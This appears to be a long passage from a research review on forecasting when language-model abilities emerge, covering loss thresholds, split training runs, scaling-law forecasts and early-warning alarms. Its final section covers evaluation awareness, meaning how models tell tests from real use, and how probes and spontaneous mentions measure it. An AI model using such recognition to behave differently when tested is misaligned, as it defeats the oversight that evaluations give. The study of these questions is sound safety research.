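Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for sudden changes in larger models by plotting benchmark scores against training loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models of different sizes got nearly the same scores at the same loss, but their scores did not fall on one curve when plotted against compute.

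On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and only then began to rise. The four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese, and two versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They write the score, with chance set to zero, as

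$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss $L$ falls.

The curve bends upward at the loss threshold rather than jumping. Berti and colleagues' survey describes the improvement as abrupt, but Du and colleagues report that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss has passed the threshold. The flat part before the bend is what makes warning difficult. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks. Nobody could have extrapolated the later rise from those scores. Too small a test doesn't explain them, at least on MMLU, whose 14,042 questions give a standard error of less than 0.4 percentage points around a score of 25%.

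To check whether pass/fail scoring had created the kink, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two graded scores, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The kink remained in the probability of the correct choice. The Brier score began improving earlier, but Du and colleagues show that it can improve without any gain in ability, so the earlier improvement need not mean that the ability was growing all along. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5 on average, while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better, although neither model has used the question. Until the loss reached the threshold, the Brier scores were no better than 0.75.

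Du and colleagues make the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA result, where emergence disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, uniform guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smaller models' smooth improvement would then reflect less overconfident guessing, and the ability to pick the right option would still appear only in the largest model.

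This is good evidence that a graded score doesn't always remove a sharp bend, but it covers only two benchmarks. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K by exact match alone, so the flat start there could still come from the scoring. The value of 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenizer, so another developer could not use it as an alarm level. Berti and colleagues raise another difficulty, citing Elhady and colleagues, who found two models with matching perplexity that differed dramatically on downstream tasks.

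Berti and colleagues also describe a case that doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how many of the facts a model memorised. Below a certain share of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Memorisation rose sharply both as the share increased and as the models grew, and the sharp change also appeared in the validation loss.

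### Training runs that split into two groups

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the data may produce one model with an ability and one without it. Suppose successful runs score 90% on some task, failed runs score 5%, and larger models are more likely to succeed.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
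| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The mean rises steadily, although no run ever scores close to 30% or 56%. Developers of large models usually do only one training run per size. In this example, they would see a single clean jump 71% of the time, though not always at the same size. About a quarter of the time, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

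*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports this pattern in real networks. The researchers trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At the smallest sizes, every run failed. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer in a separate series, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. The most common score jumped at a larger size, when success became more likely than failure.

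There are therefore two thresholds in model size. The size at which at least some runs can learn the task arrived abruptly, while the size at which a typical run learns it depends on gradually improving odds. The gap between them could give lead time to someone who trained many small models and looked at the best of them. A single failed run is weak evidence that other runs of the same size will fail, because it can't rule out a success rate as high as 95% at the 95% confidence level.

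The researchers also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. For each addition problem they took the loss on the worst token of the answer, then averaged these values:

$$\text{error}(f,X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{i<|x|} L\big(f(x_{0\ldots i-1}),\,x_i\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ is the set of problems, and $L$ is the loss on token $x_i$ given the correct tokens before it. The runs still formed two groups under this score, even though it has no cutoff and does not multiply errors over the length of the answer.

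They found a similar split in grammar. Small models learned to turn statements such as "The boy who can swim will wait" into questions, from examples that fitted two different rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front ("Will the boy who can swim wait?"), and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which produces nonsense here. Only the first rule works on the test sentences. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule, so an average over the six-layer runs would not describe any of them.

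Splitting may also explain some curves on which performance gets worse before it improves, a pattern that the pass/fail formula cannot produce. On a counting task, mean accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Successful runs kept improving throughout, but the mean dipped because fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained it further on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero on MMLU. With more than 20%, all of them scored around 25%, the guessing level, or higher. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another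 at 25% or above. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B did not split at 10%, and its runs consistently scored around the guessing level or better.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). In some of the other conditions, the loss on answers revealed groups that accuracy had hidden. But the training loss formed one smooth peak across the 80 runs, so someone monitoring only that loss would not have known that the models differed.

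These runs all began with most of the same trained weights, so they are not fully independent and are a weaker guide to what would happen if a developer trained Qwen from scratch 80 times.

### Learning to answer the question

Guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%, so a model that scores near zero is doing worse than guessing. The researchers attribute the low-scoring group of Qwen runs to a failure to answer in the required multiple-choice format. The shift is real because some runs can answer multiple-choice questions and others can't, but it is weak evidence of whether the models know any history or law.

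A similar explanation might apply to the tipping point that Du and colleagues found. Their models scored 25% before the threshold, so they were evidently choosing among the options. But they could still have been unable to match an option's letter to its content, in which case a graded score based on the letters would also have stayed flat.

A model can know a fact well before it can show that knowledge on a particular kind of question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a set of facts in several formats throughout a model's training. The model became competent at sentence completion at 70,000 training steps, at open questions by 85,000 and at multiple choice by 99,000. Multiple-choice questions with a negation took 868,000 steps. A tester who used only the negated questions would have detected the knowledge after about 12 times as many steps as one who used sentence completion.

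*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) offers similar evidence from models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters that were given extra training on particular benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, some models then showed the ability at an earlier stage than they otherwise would have, which suggests that they had the capacity for it but had seen too few relevant examples.

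But answer format probably isn't the whole explanation for Du and colleagues' result. Scores on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the beginning. If the models had been unable to handle multiple choice until the loss reached 2.2, RACE scores should have stayed flat until then as well. Du and colleagues think the difference is difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer and MMLU requires outside knowledge. Both explanations could be partly right, and testing the same MMLU questions in an open format would help show how much each one accounts for.

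The distinction matters for warning mainly because it affects whether an alarm tied to the jump comes on time. The alarm is on time if the model gains the knowledge at the jump, but if the model only learns the test format then, it may have had the knowledge for some time, and anyone able to draw it out another way could already have used it.

### The leaderboard reanalysis

The main evidence against sharp shifts in ordinary models comes from Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues. Sun and Wang argue that most reports of sudden jumps rest on a few famous models, so they analysed two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. One covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the other covered 4,569 models on six harder ones. They fitted curves relating score to model size while allowing for differences between architectures.

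None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. The fitted curves were continuous and often wavy. They levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier set and 84 billion on the harder one. On three of the harder benchmarks, scores declined beyond that point.

This is a useful correction to the idea that an ability appears at the same size in every model. It is much weaker evidence about what happens within a single model family, because the method fits smooth curves, which round off any sudden jump, and pools models with different training data. If one family acquired an ability at 3 billion parameters, another at 10 billion and a third at 30 billion, the pooled curve would rise gradually across that range even though every family had jumped.

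The evidence for real shifts comes mostly from small models. The counting, addition and grammar experiments used small networks that researchers could train hundreds of times on narrow tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a change in word statistics that did not show up in the loss. Its model had 3.6 million parameters and was trained on Shakespeare. The Qwen models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Du and colleagues went up to 32 billion, but they trained each of their three main models only once and did not look for an internal change. Researchers have shown convincingly that sharp shifts can occur, but not how often they occur in the largest current models.

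### Telling a real shift from an apparent jump

The easiest check is to rescore the same answers in several ways, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. But a graded score has to measure the right thing. Du and colleagues object to using only the perplexity of the right option, since perplexity can fall at the same rate for right and wrong options. They also insist on marking the score that uninformed guessing would earn. A jump that still appears after these checks is more likely to be real, but it could still come from a change in how the model handles the format, so at least one of the alternatives should require the answer in a different form.

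A tester can also plot each item separately. If the mean rises because all the items are slowly becoming easier, the probability of the right answer should rise gradually on each. If the model is acquiring individual skills, the probability should jump on some items and stay flat on others. *LLM360 K2* (2025) took a similar approach with a 65-billion-parameter model, dividing 120 checkpoints into six equal groups. The model failed most of the sample questions throughout, began to improve on a few in the fifth group, and lost the ability to solve some problems it had solved earlier. The developers call these findings preliminary.

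Opposite trends can also cancel out. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 56 models and drew separate curves for questions of different difficulty. As models scale, performance on some groups of questions falls before it rises, while on others it rises before it falls. Berti and colleagues note that the overlap can make overall performance look stagnant. If accuracy rose from 20% to 30% on half the questions and fell from 30% to 20% on the other half, the mean would stay at 25%.

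Single items are noisy, however. If a model guessed on all 14,042 MMLU questions at eight checkpoints, it would get about 17 of them wrong at the first four checkpoints and right at the last four. A tester should look for groups of related items that change together, and confirm the change with new items of the same kind.

Training models of the same size many times shows whether a jump is due to model size or luck. Even ten runs can be too few, because if 10% of runs succeed, all ten will fail about 35% of the time. At the largest scales, even a second run may be too expensive, and a developer would have to rely on smaller models or on retraining part of a finished one, as in the Qwen experiment.

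The most direct evidence of a real shift is a change inside the network that coincides with the jump. Berti and colleagues require an internal mechanism, following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who want one that explains the behaviour and is simpler than the full set of weights. Many things change during training, so coincidence alone is weak evidence, and researchers should also disable the mechanism to see whether the ability disappears. Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have not been tested this way.

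Internal signals are also of limited use for forecasting because finding one mechanism doesn't rule out others. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports that when the attention pattern in BERT was suppressed, the model went through a different transition and improved by another route. A monitor that looked only for the usual pattern would have missed this transition.

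## Forecasting when a precursor will appear

A smooth score helps with warning only if it can be used to predict when the pass/fail score will cross the alarm level. Jason Wei noted the lack of evidence that it can, and several groups have since tried to make such predictions, most often with a two-stage forecast.

In the first stage, a developer trains a series of small models, plots the negative log-probability of the right answers against training compute, and extends the curve to predict the value at the next model's compute budget. In the second stage, the developer converts that prediction into accuracy, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama 3 as an example of this method.

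For a test with four options, the second curve might be

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}},$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of the right answer, $L_0$ is the midpoint of the rise and $k$ sets its steepness. Suppose that $k$ is 10 and $L_0$ is 1.0. A model with an $L$ of 1.0 scores 62.5%, but a forecaster who expected 1.1 would have predicted 45%. An error of 0.1 in the first stage becomes an error of 17 percentage points in the second.

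The second stage is also hard to fit before the ability appears. With these values, a model with an $L$ of 1.4 scores 26%, which only a large test could distinguish from guessing. If every model so far has an $L$ of 1.4 or more, a midpoint of 0.5 fits their scores almost as well as a midpoint of 1.0. The developer then can't tell how far $L$ must fall before the ability appears, even knowing how fast it is falling.

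### The probability of wrong answers

Two-stage forecasts assume that a given probability on the right answer always produces about the same accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined this assumption in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Their team included all three researchers behind the 2023 mirage paper. They followed each item through the steps that turn a log-probability into a pass or fail:

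$$\log p(\text{right}) \;\rightarrow\; p(\text{right}) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)} \;\rightarrow\; 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

The first two quantities compare the right answer with everything the model could write next. The third is the right option's share of the probability the model gives to the listed options. The model passes the item if the right option has a larger share than any other option.

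On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with training compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Only about 40% of questions reached that level when the score was the right answer's share of the probability among the options, and pass/fail scores correlated with compute even more weakly. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

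Predictability is lost because passing an item also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a newer model raises the probability of the right option from 0.02 to 0.04 but raises that of the strongest wrong option from 0.01 to 0.06. The log-probability of the right option has improved, but the newer model fails an item that the older one passed.

These changes need not cancel out over a large test. If the right option has a probability of 0.04 on every item and the strongest wrong option has 0.03, accuracy is 100%. If the strongest wrong option instead has 0.01 on half the items and 0.05 on the other half, its average is still 0.03, but accuracy is 50%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the probabilities of wrong options vary from item to item, not just their average.

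The mirage paper used the Brier score to remove the sudden jumps called emergence, but that score doesn't solve this problem, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that it tracked compute no better than the right option's share did. A score can therefore remove a jump from a curve without making the next point easier to predict.

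The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each item. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. But at any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong options ranged over several orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends.

### How often scaling laws hold

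Some forecasters start from a model's loss on ordinary held-out text instead of its log-probabilities on the task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by reanalysing 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. In the best case, a task score $y$ follows

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $x$ is the held-out loss and the forecaster fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ to each task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising.

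Some of the other 61% may still be predictable. Lourie and colleagues counted S-shaped curves as irregular because they are difficult to extrapolate, but a forecaster with data from the rising part could still fit one. The 39% also comes from one set of experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' models but rose predictably in another group's models, which were tested with more answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, the second group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

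The choice of held-out text also affects the forecast. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on two different collections of data followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but when they measured it on programming code, one collection looked much better than the other. A developer who sets an alarm level in terms of loss would also have to specify the text used to measure it.

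*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss and capability corresponded across model sizes, architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Developers often change their data between model generations, so this condition may not hold when a forecast matters.

Berti and colleagues describe how badly perplexity predicted downstream performance for two models that Elhady and colleagues compared. The models had matching perplexity, and both were versions of Llama 2 7B trained further on Basque text, but one model's training mix also included 20% English text. The model with English gained eight points on downstream tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. The model without English immediately began to lose its ability to tell right from wrong options, but this did not change its chosen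 answers until about step 3,000. Tracking the wrong options would have given earlier notice than either perplexity or accuracy.

### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues dispense with the intermediate score and fit accuracy to training compute $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants for each benchmark. The formula can be rearranged as $Q = e^{-A/C^{\alpha}}$, which has the same form as the mirage paper's exact-match formula, with compute in place of model size. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fitted their data, and they do not claim to explain why it fits.

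They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller training runs, and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the difference to first-stage errors that the second stage amplifies.

The 2.0% makes the direct method look more accurate than it was overall, because it equals the average error on just five of the multiple-choice benchmarks. Across all twelve benchmarks, the average error was 4.7%, and the error reached 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a set of coding problems. Those two tests require the model to produce its own answer, as most tests of dangerous precursors would.

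Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve. It fitted the smaller runs better than the simple formula did, but its average error on the larger runs was higher, at 2.7% on the same five benchmarks. Choosing between the two curves by their fit to the smaller runs would therefore have led to a less accurate forecast.

They report that each intermediate score they tried, including log-probability and the Brier score, closely predicted accuracy on whole benchmarks, with an $R^2$ above 0.95. This can be consistent with the finding that wrong options disrupt prediction, because Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied individual items. An average can follow a regular trend even when its items don't, provided that the mix of wrong-option probabilities changes steadily with scale. The mix may change steadily across a broad benchmark but not across the few items that matter to a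 particular harm.

The direct method's main drawback for warning is that it needs models that can already do some of the task. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance because those scores were too noisy. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which used models trained with up to a thousand times less compute, also needed models that could already do some of the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* classes OpenAI's forecast as one of an ability that had already emerged.

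### Forecasting before any model beats chance

The researchers behind *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* wanted to forecast an ability while every available model was still guessing. They used the fact that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of a task, can bring out the ability in weaker models. Like Du and colleagues, they assume a threshold $E$ in the pretraining loss $L$, but with a straight-line rise beyond it:

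$$\text{score} = A\max(E-L,\,0)+B.$$

$B$ is the score from guessing and $A$ is the slope of the rise. The more examples the researchers use for fine-tuning, the higher the loss at which the rise begins. They model this as

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

where $D$ is the number of examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, fit the curve, and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of where the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

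They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public model family, using saved checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model for the forecast and the 7- and 13-billion models to check it. On all four benchmarks, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the true point (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). By withholding the stronger checkpoints, they then measured how far ahead the method could see:

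| Benchmark | Compute of the earliest model with the ability, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, a grammar test | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is based on the earliest successful forecast, although a later one, made with more data, narrowly missed. The 0.1-nat tolerance is also more generous than it sounds. In the researchers' LLaMA 2 example, models with 70 billion and about 325 billion parameters differed by 0.15 nats. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to almost a threefold difference in model size.

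That example was a real forecast, on a hard set of coding problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning the existing models, the researchers predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model in the family to test this prediction on.

A range of about four times the compute is short for a warning system. If a developer uses ten times as much compute for each new model, the current model could be too weak to be used to predict what the next one will do. What the fine-tuned models can do may still be a warning, since anyone with the weights and suitable examples could fine-tune them too. The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of an ability or brings out one the model already has. They also expect it to work less well for tasks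 that combine many skills, such as those AI agents carry out.

Forecasters can also look for changes hidden by a flat average score. Berti and colleagues describe one method, Slice-and-Sandwich, from research on U-shaped scaling. It separates easy questions from hard ones, extends a curve for each group, and combines the results. It forecast the rise in performance on MMLU, Persian question answering and arithmetic better than a single S-shaped curve did. But it used existing results to decide which questions were hard and where the threshold was, and a developer facing a new ability would not have those results.

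Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, leave the model unchanged and run it on a solution written by an expert. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step when given the previous ones. At each token, they record statistics such as whether the expert's choice is among the model's five most likely, then take a weighted average across tokens. They combine ten statistics with eight weightings to get 80 candidate scores, and select the one that extrapolates best on part of the data.

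One test of this method used a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, a public model. The forecasts used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. Forecasts from the new scores had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for those from loss and 5.5 for those from compute. The new scores gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, but their worst errors were smaller. On HellaSwag, all three methods fitted the early checkpoints well ($R^2$ above 0.9), yet the loss-based forecast was off by 9 points and the new one by 0.3.

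All ten were ordinary multiple-choice tests that didn't involve difficult reasoning. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems or on tasks for AI agents. The method also requires expert solutions, which may be hard to obtain or unwise to write down for a dangerous task.

### Thirty training runs with different arrival times

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) asks the narrower question of whether a signal from inside a network can show when an ability will arrive during training. The paper is a single-author preprint on very small models, but Howe measures both how early the warnings come and how often they are false.

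The ability is induction, the copying of repeated text by induction heads. Induction first requires a previous-token head, a component of the network that tracks which token came just before each position. Howe monitored this head and issued a warning when its score reached 0.10.

He trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting values. He counted induction as present once a model predicted repeated sequences at least 2 nats better on two tests in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

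The internal signal and a threshold on the training loss both ranked the 30 arrival times almost perfectly, each with a rank correlation of 0.977, although Howe chose the best loss threshold with hindsight. But the internal signal gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point, while the loss threshold gave 50 steps. In at least one run, the loss crossed its threshold 25 steps after induction had arrived.

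Rank correlation can't show this difference because it measures only whether runs trigger the alarm in the same order that they gain the ability. An alarm that always sounded just as the ability appeared would score a perfect 1, even though it gave no advance warning. Howe had planned to compare the signals on correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake.

A graded score for the behaviour itself did worse. Partial credit made the curve more gradual, with the models' ability to predict repeated sequences rising a little before the sharp improvement, but the timing of that early rise had almost no correlation (−0.03) with when induction arrived.

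Howe then used half the runs to estimate the delay between alarm and arrival, and predicted a 300-step window for each of the other 15. All 15 arrivals fell inside their windows. The task was fairly easy, since someone who ignored the signals and always guessed step 6,525 would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps, but a 300-step window is a clear improvement on that guess. With the rule fixed in advance, the window also contained the arrival in 10 of 10 new runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language.

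To measure false alarms, Howe trained networks that could not acquire induction, and none of them set off the alarm. Ten had no repeated sequences in their training data to learn it from, and five had only one layer, which is too few.

He suspected that this language made the test too easy, because the previous-token head was useful only for induction. He therefore designed a second language in which each token depends partly on the token two places earlier, so that the head also helps with ordinary prediction. In this language, the internal signal raised a false alarm in all 10 runs in which induction could not form.

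Sounding the alarm only when the internal signal and the graded behavioural score both crossed their thresholds at the same test removed all 10 false alarms. In 10 runs where induction formed, the combined signal ranked the arrival times perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Although the behavioural score had been useless for timing in the first language, here it could confirm that the component was being used for induction.

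| Signal | Rank correlation | Median warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language, internal signal | 0.977 | 975 steps | 0 of 10 runs without repetition |
| First language, training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps | Not given |
| Second language, internal signal | Not given | Not given | 10 of 10 |
| Second language, internal and behavioural signals together | 1.000 | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

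The fixed delay also failed when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between alarm and arrival. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to arrival, so Howe replaced the delay with a ratio. Under the new rule, an alarm at step $t$ predicts arrival between steps $1.11t$ and $1.36t$. Arrival fell within this window in all five runs of a further test, but the window is wider than before. After an alarm at step 5,500, it spans 1,375 steps instead of 300.

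Larger public models provide weaker support for the previous-token head as an early signal of induction. In three families, the head formed before induction did. In OLMo-2, for example, it was present after 1 billion tokens of training, when induction was still absent. But the five Pythia models examined all acquired induction at about the same point, and each had only one training run, so we can't tell from them whether the signal predicts differences between runs.

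Howe also tested alarms for grokking and reports several failures. One forecaster gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms, but no warning when he altered the training procedure. It had avoided false alarms by relying on features that the alteration disrupted. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning until a follow-up showed that it mostly detected his interventions in training.

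### Judging a warning score

These experiments support judging a warning score by both its lead time and its false alarms, regardless of how smooth its curve is or how strongly it correlates with arrival times. Both measures are needed because an alarm that sounds at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time, while one that waits until the ability has arrived is never false.

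By this standard, the other forecasts in this section are only half tested. Fine-tuning correctly located the rise on four benchmarks, but the larger OpenLLaMA models acquired the ability on all four, so those results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The same is true of forecasts checked only on benchmarks where models are known to improve. Krajewski and colleagues trained some models on web text alone, and these stayed at chance on code and maths. Models like these could be used to test for false alarms.

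Zero false alarms in ten runs is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. By the formula for straight failures, the true rate could be as high as 26%. Howe counts 33 runs without a false alarm when he uses the right signal for each language. That would lower the upper bound to about 9% if the runs were a random sample of the cases a developer will face, but they were not, and the second language shows how much the result depends on which cases the tester includes.

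Even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when few of the monitored abilities are about to appear. Suppose a signal catches 90% of the abilities that will arrive in the next model and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. If one monitored ability in 20 will arrive, only 32% of the alarms will be correct.

The lead time has to be long enough for the developer to act. If the 84% ratio held for a large model that gained an ability on day 100 of training, the warning would come on day 84. Sixteen days may be enough to pause training and run more tests, but probably not to develop new safeguards. There is no evidence that the ratio holds at that scale or for other abilities.

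Howe lists two larger obstacles to his method. It needs a known internal component that forms before the ability, and nobody has identified one for most dangerous abilities. Developers of the largest models also have only one training run and no comparable runs in which the ability could not form. He suggests creating such runs by removing the training data that the ability depends on or by using an architecture that cannot support it. Developers would probably have to create these runs with small models and then show that the alarm still works on large ones.

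## One precursor under several scores: recognising a test

Howe could check his alarm because he had a clear rule for when a network had acquired induction. Researchers have no agreed rule for when a model has acquired *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use, and they have tracked it with several scores. In one study, evaluation awareness rises with model size as a power law. In another it falls steadily across one model family, and in a third the way developers train a model matters more than its size.

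### Three ways to measure it

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Testers then summarise the answers to many such questions as an accuracy or an AUROC. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that direct questions have a weakness, because asking about tests may itself prime the model with the idea of a test.

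Testers can instead count *spontaneous mentions*, passages where a model says, unprompted, that it may be in a test. A mention is good evidence that the model has considered the possibility, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it hasn't. The rates also vary widely. Li and colleagues cite reports of less than 1% for models that don't reason in writing before they answer, and of a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

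A *linear probe* needs no answer from the model. It is a direction in the network's internal activity that separates tests from ordinary use. To find one, Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions such as whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation, once with "yes" filled in as the answer and once with "no", and recorded the activity at the answer. The probe at each layer is the difference between the average activity in the two cases, rescaled to length 1:

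$$v = \frac{\bar a_{\text{test}} - \bar a_{\text{deploy}}}{\lVert \bar a_{\text{test}} - \bar a_{\text{deploy}} \rVert}.$$

A new prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens gets the score

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t(x)\cdot v,$$

where $a_t(x)$ is the activity at token $t$. Nguyen and colleagues used this score to rank 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them benchmark questions and half real user requests. At the best layer the AUROC was 0.816. A random direction got 0.517, and ranking the prompts by length alone got 0.584, so the probe was picking up more than length. Probes built from five other sets of examples ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 on the same model and the same prompts.

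### The claimed power law

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applied this method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported a power law in model size, which it says would let developers forecast the ability in larger models. The score on its vertical axis is

$$D = \max_{\ell}\,\lvert \text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert,$$

the largest distance from chance at any layer $\ell$. The paper counts 15 models from four families, but outside the Qwen family, which it left out of the trend, it names only ten. Its text gives neither an exponent nor a measure of how well the power law fits. Since $D$ can never exceed 0.5, the law would have to break down at some size anyway.

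The score is the absolute difference between the AUROC and 0.5, so a probe that ranks prompts backwards can score the same as one that ranks them correctly. AUROCs of 0.30 and 0.70 both become 0.20. This is reasonable for testing whether the network's activity contains the information, since anyone could reverse the ranking. But if the AUROC falls from 0.45 to 0.40 to 0.30 across three models, the plotted score rises from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.20. A reader could mistake this for growing awareness, when the probe is in fact ranking prompts backwards more consistently.

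Taking the best layer raises every score, because the largest of many noisy values tends to be large. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about 0.029. If layers were independent, the best of 25 would score about 0.065 by chance and the best of 80 about 0.077, so larger models, which usually have more layers, get a small advantage. Because neighbouring layers are similar, the real advantage is even smaller, and it is too small to explain a score like the 0.316 that Nguyen and colleagues' probe would get. A bigger problem is that the curve may compare quite different parts of different networks. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the signal peaked at layer 3, which did not fit the pattern in the rest of its family.

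The study also sampled few models from each family: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one of GPT-OSS. Two sizes can show whether a score rises or falls, but not whether the trend bends. Llama 3.1 70B was the only model above 27 billion parameters, so the curve beyond that size depends on a single model.

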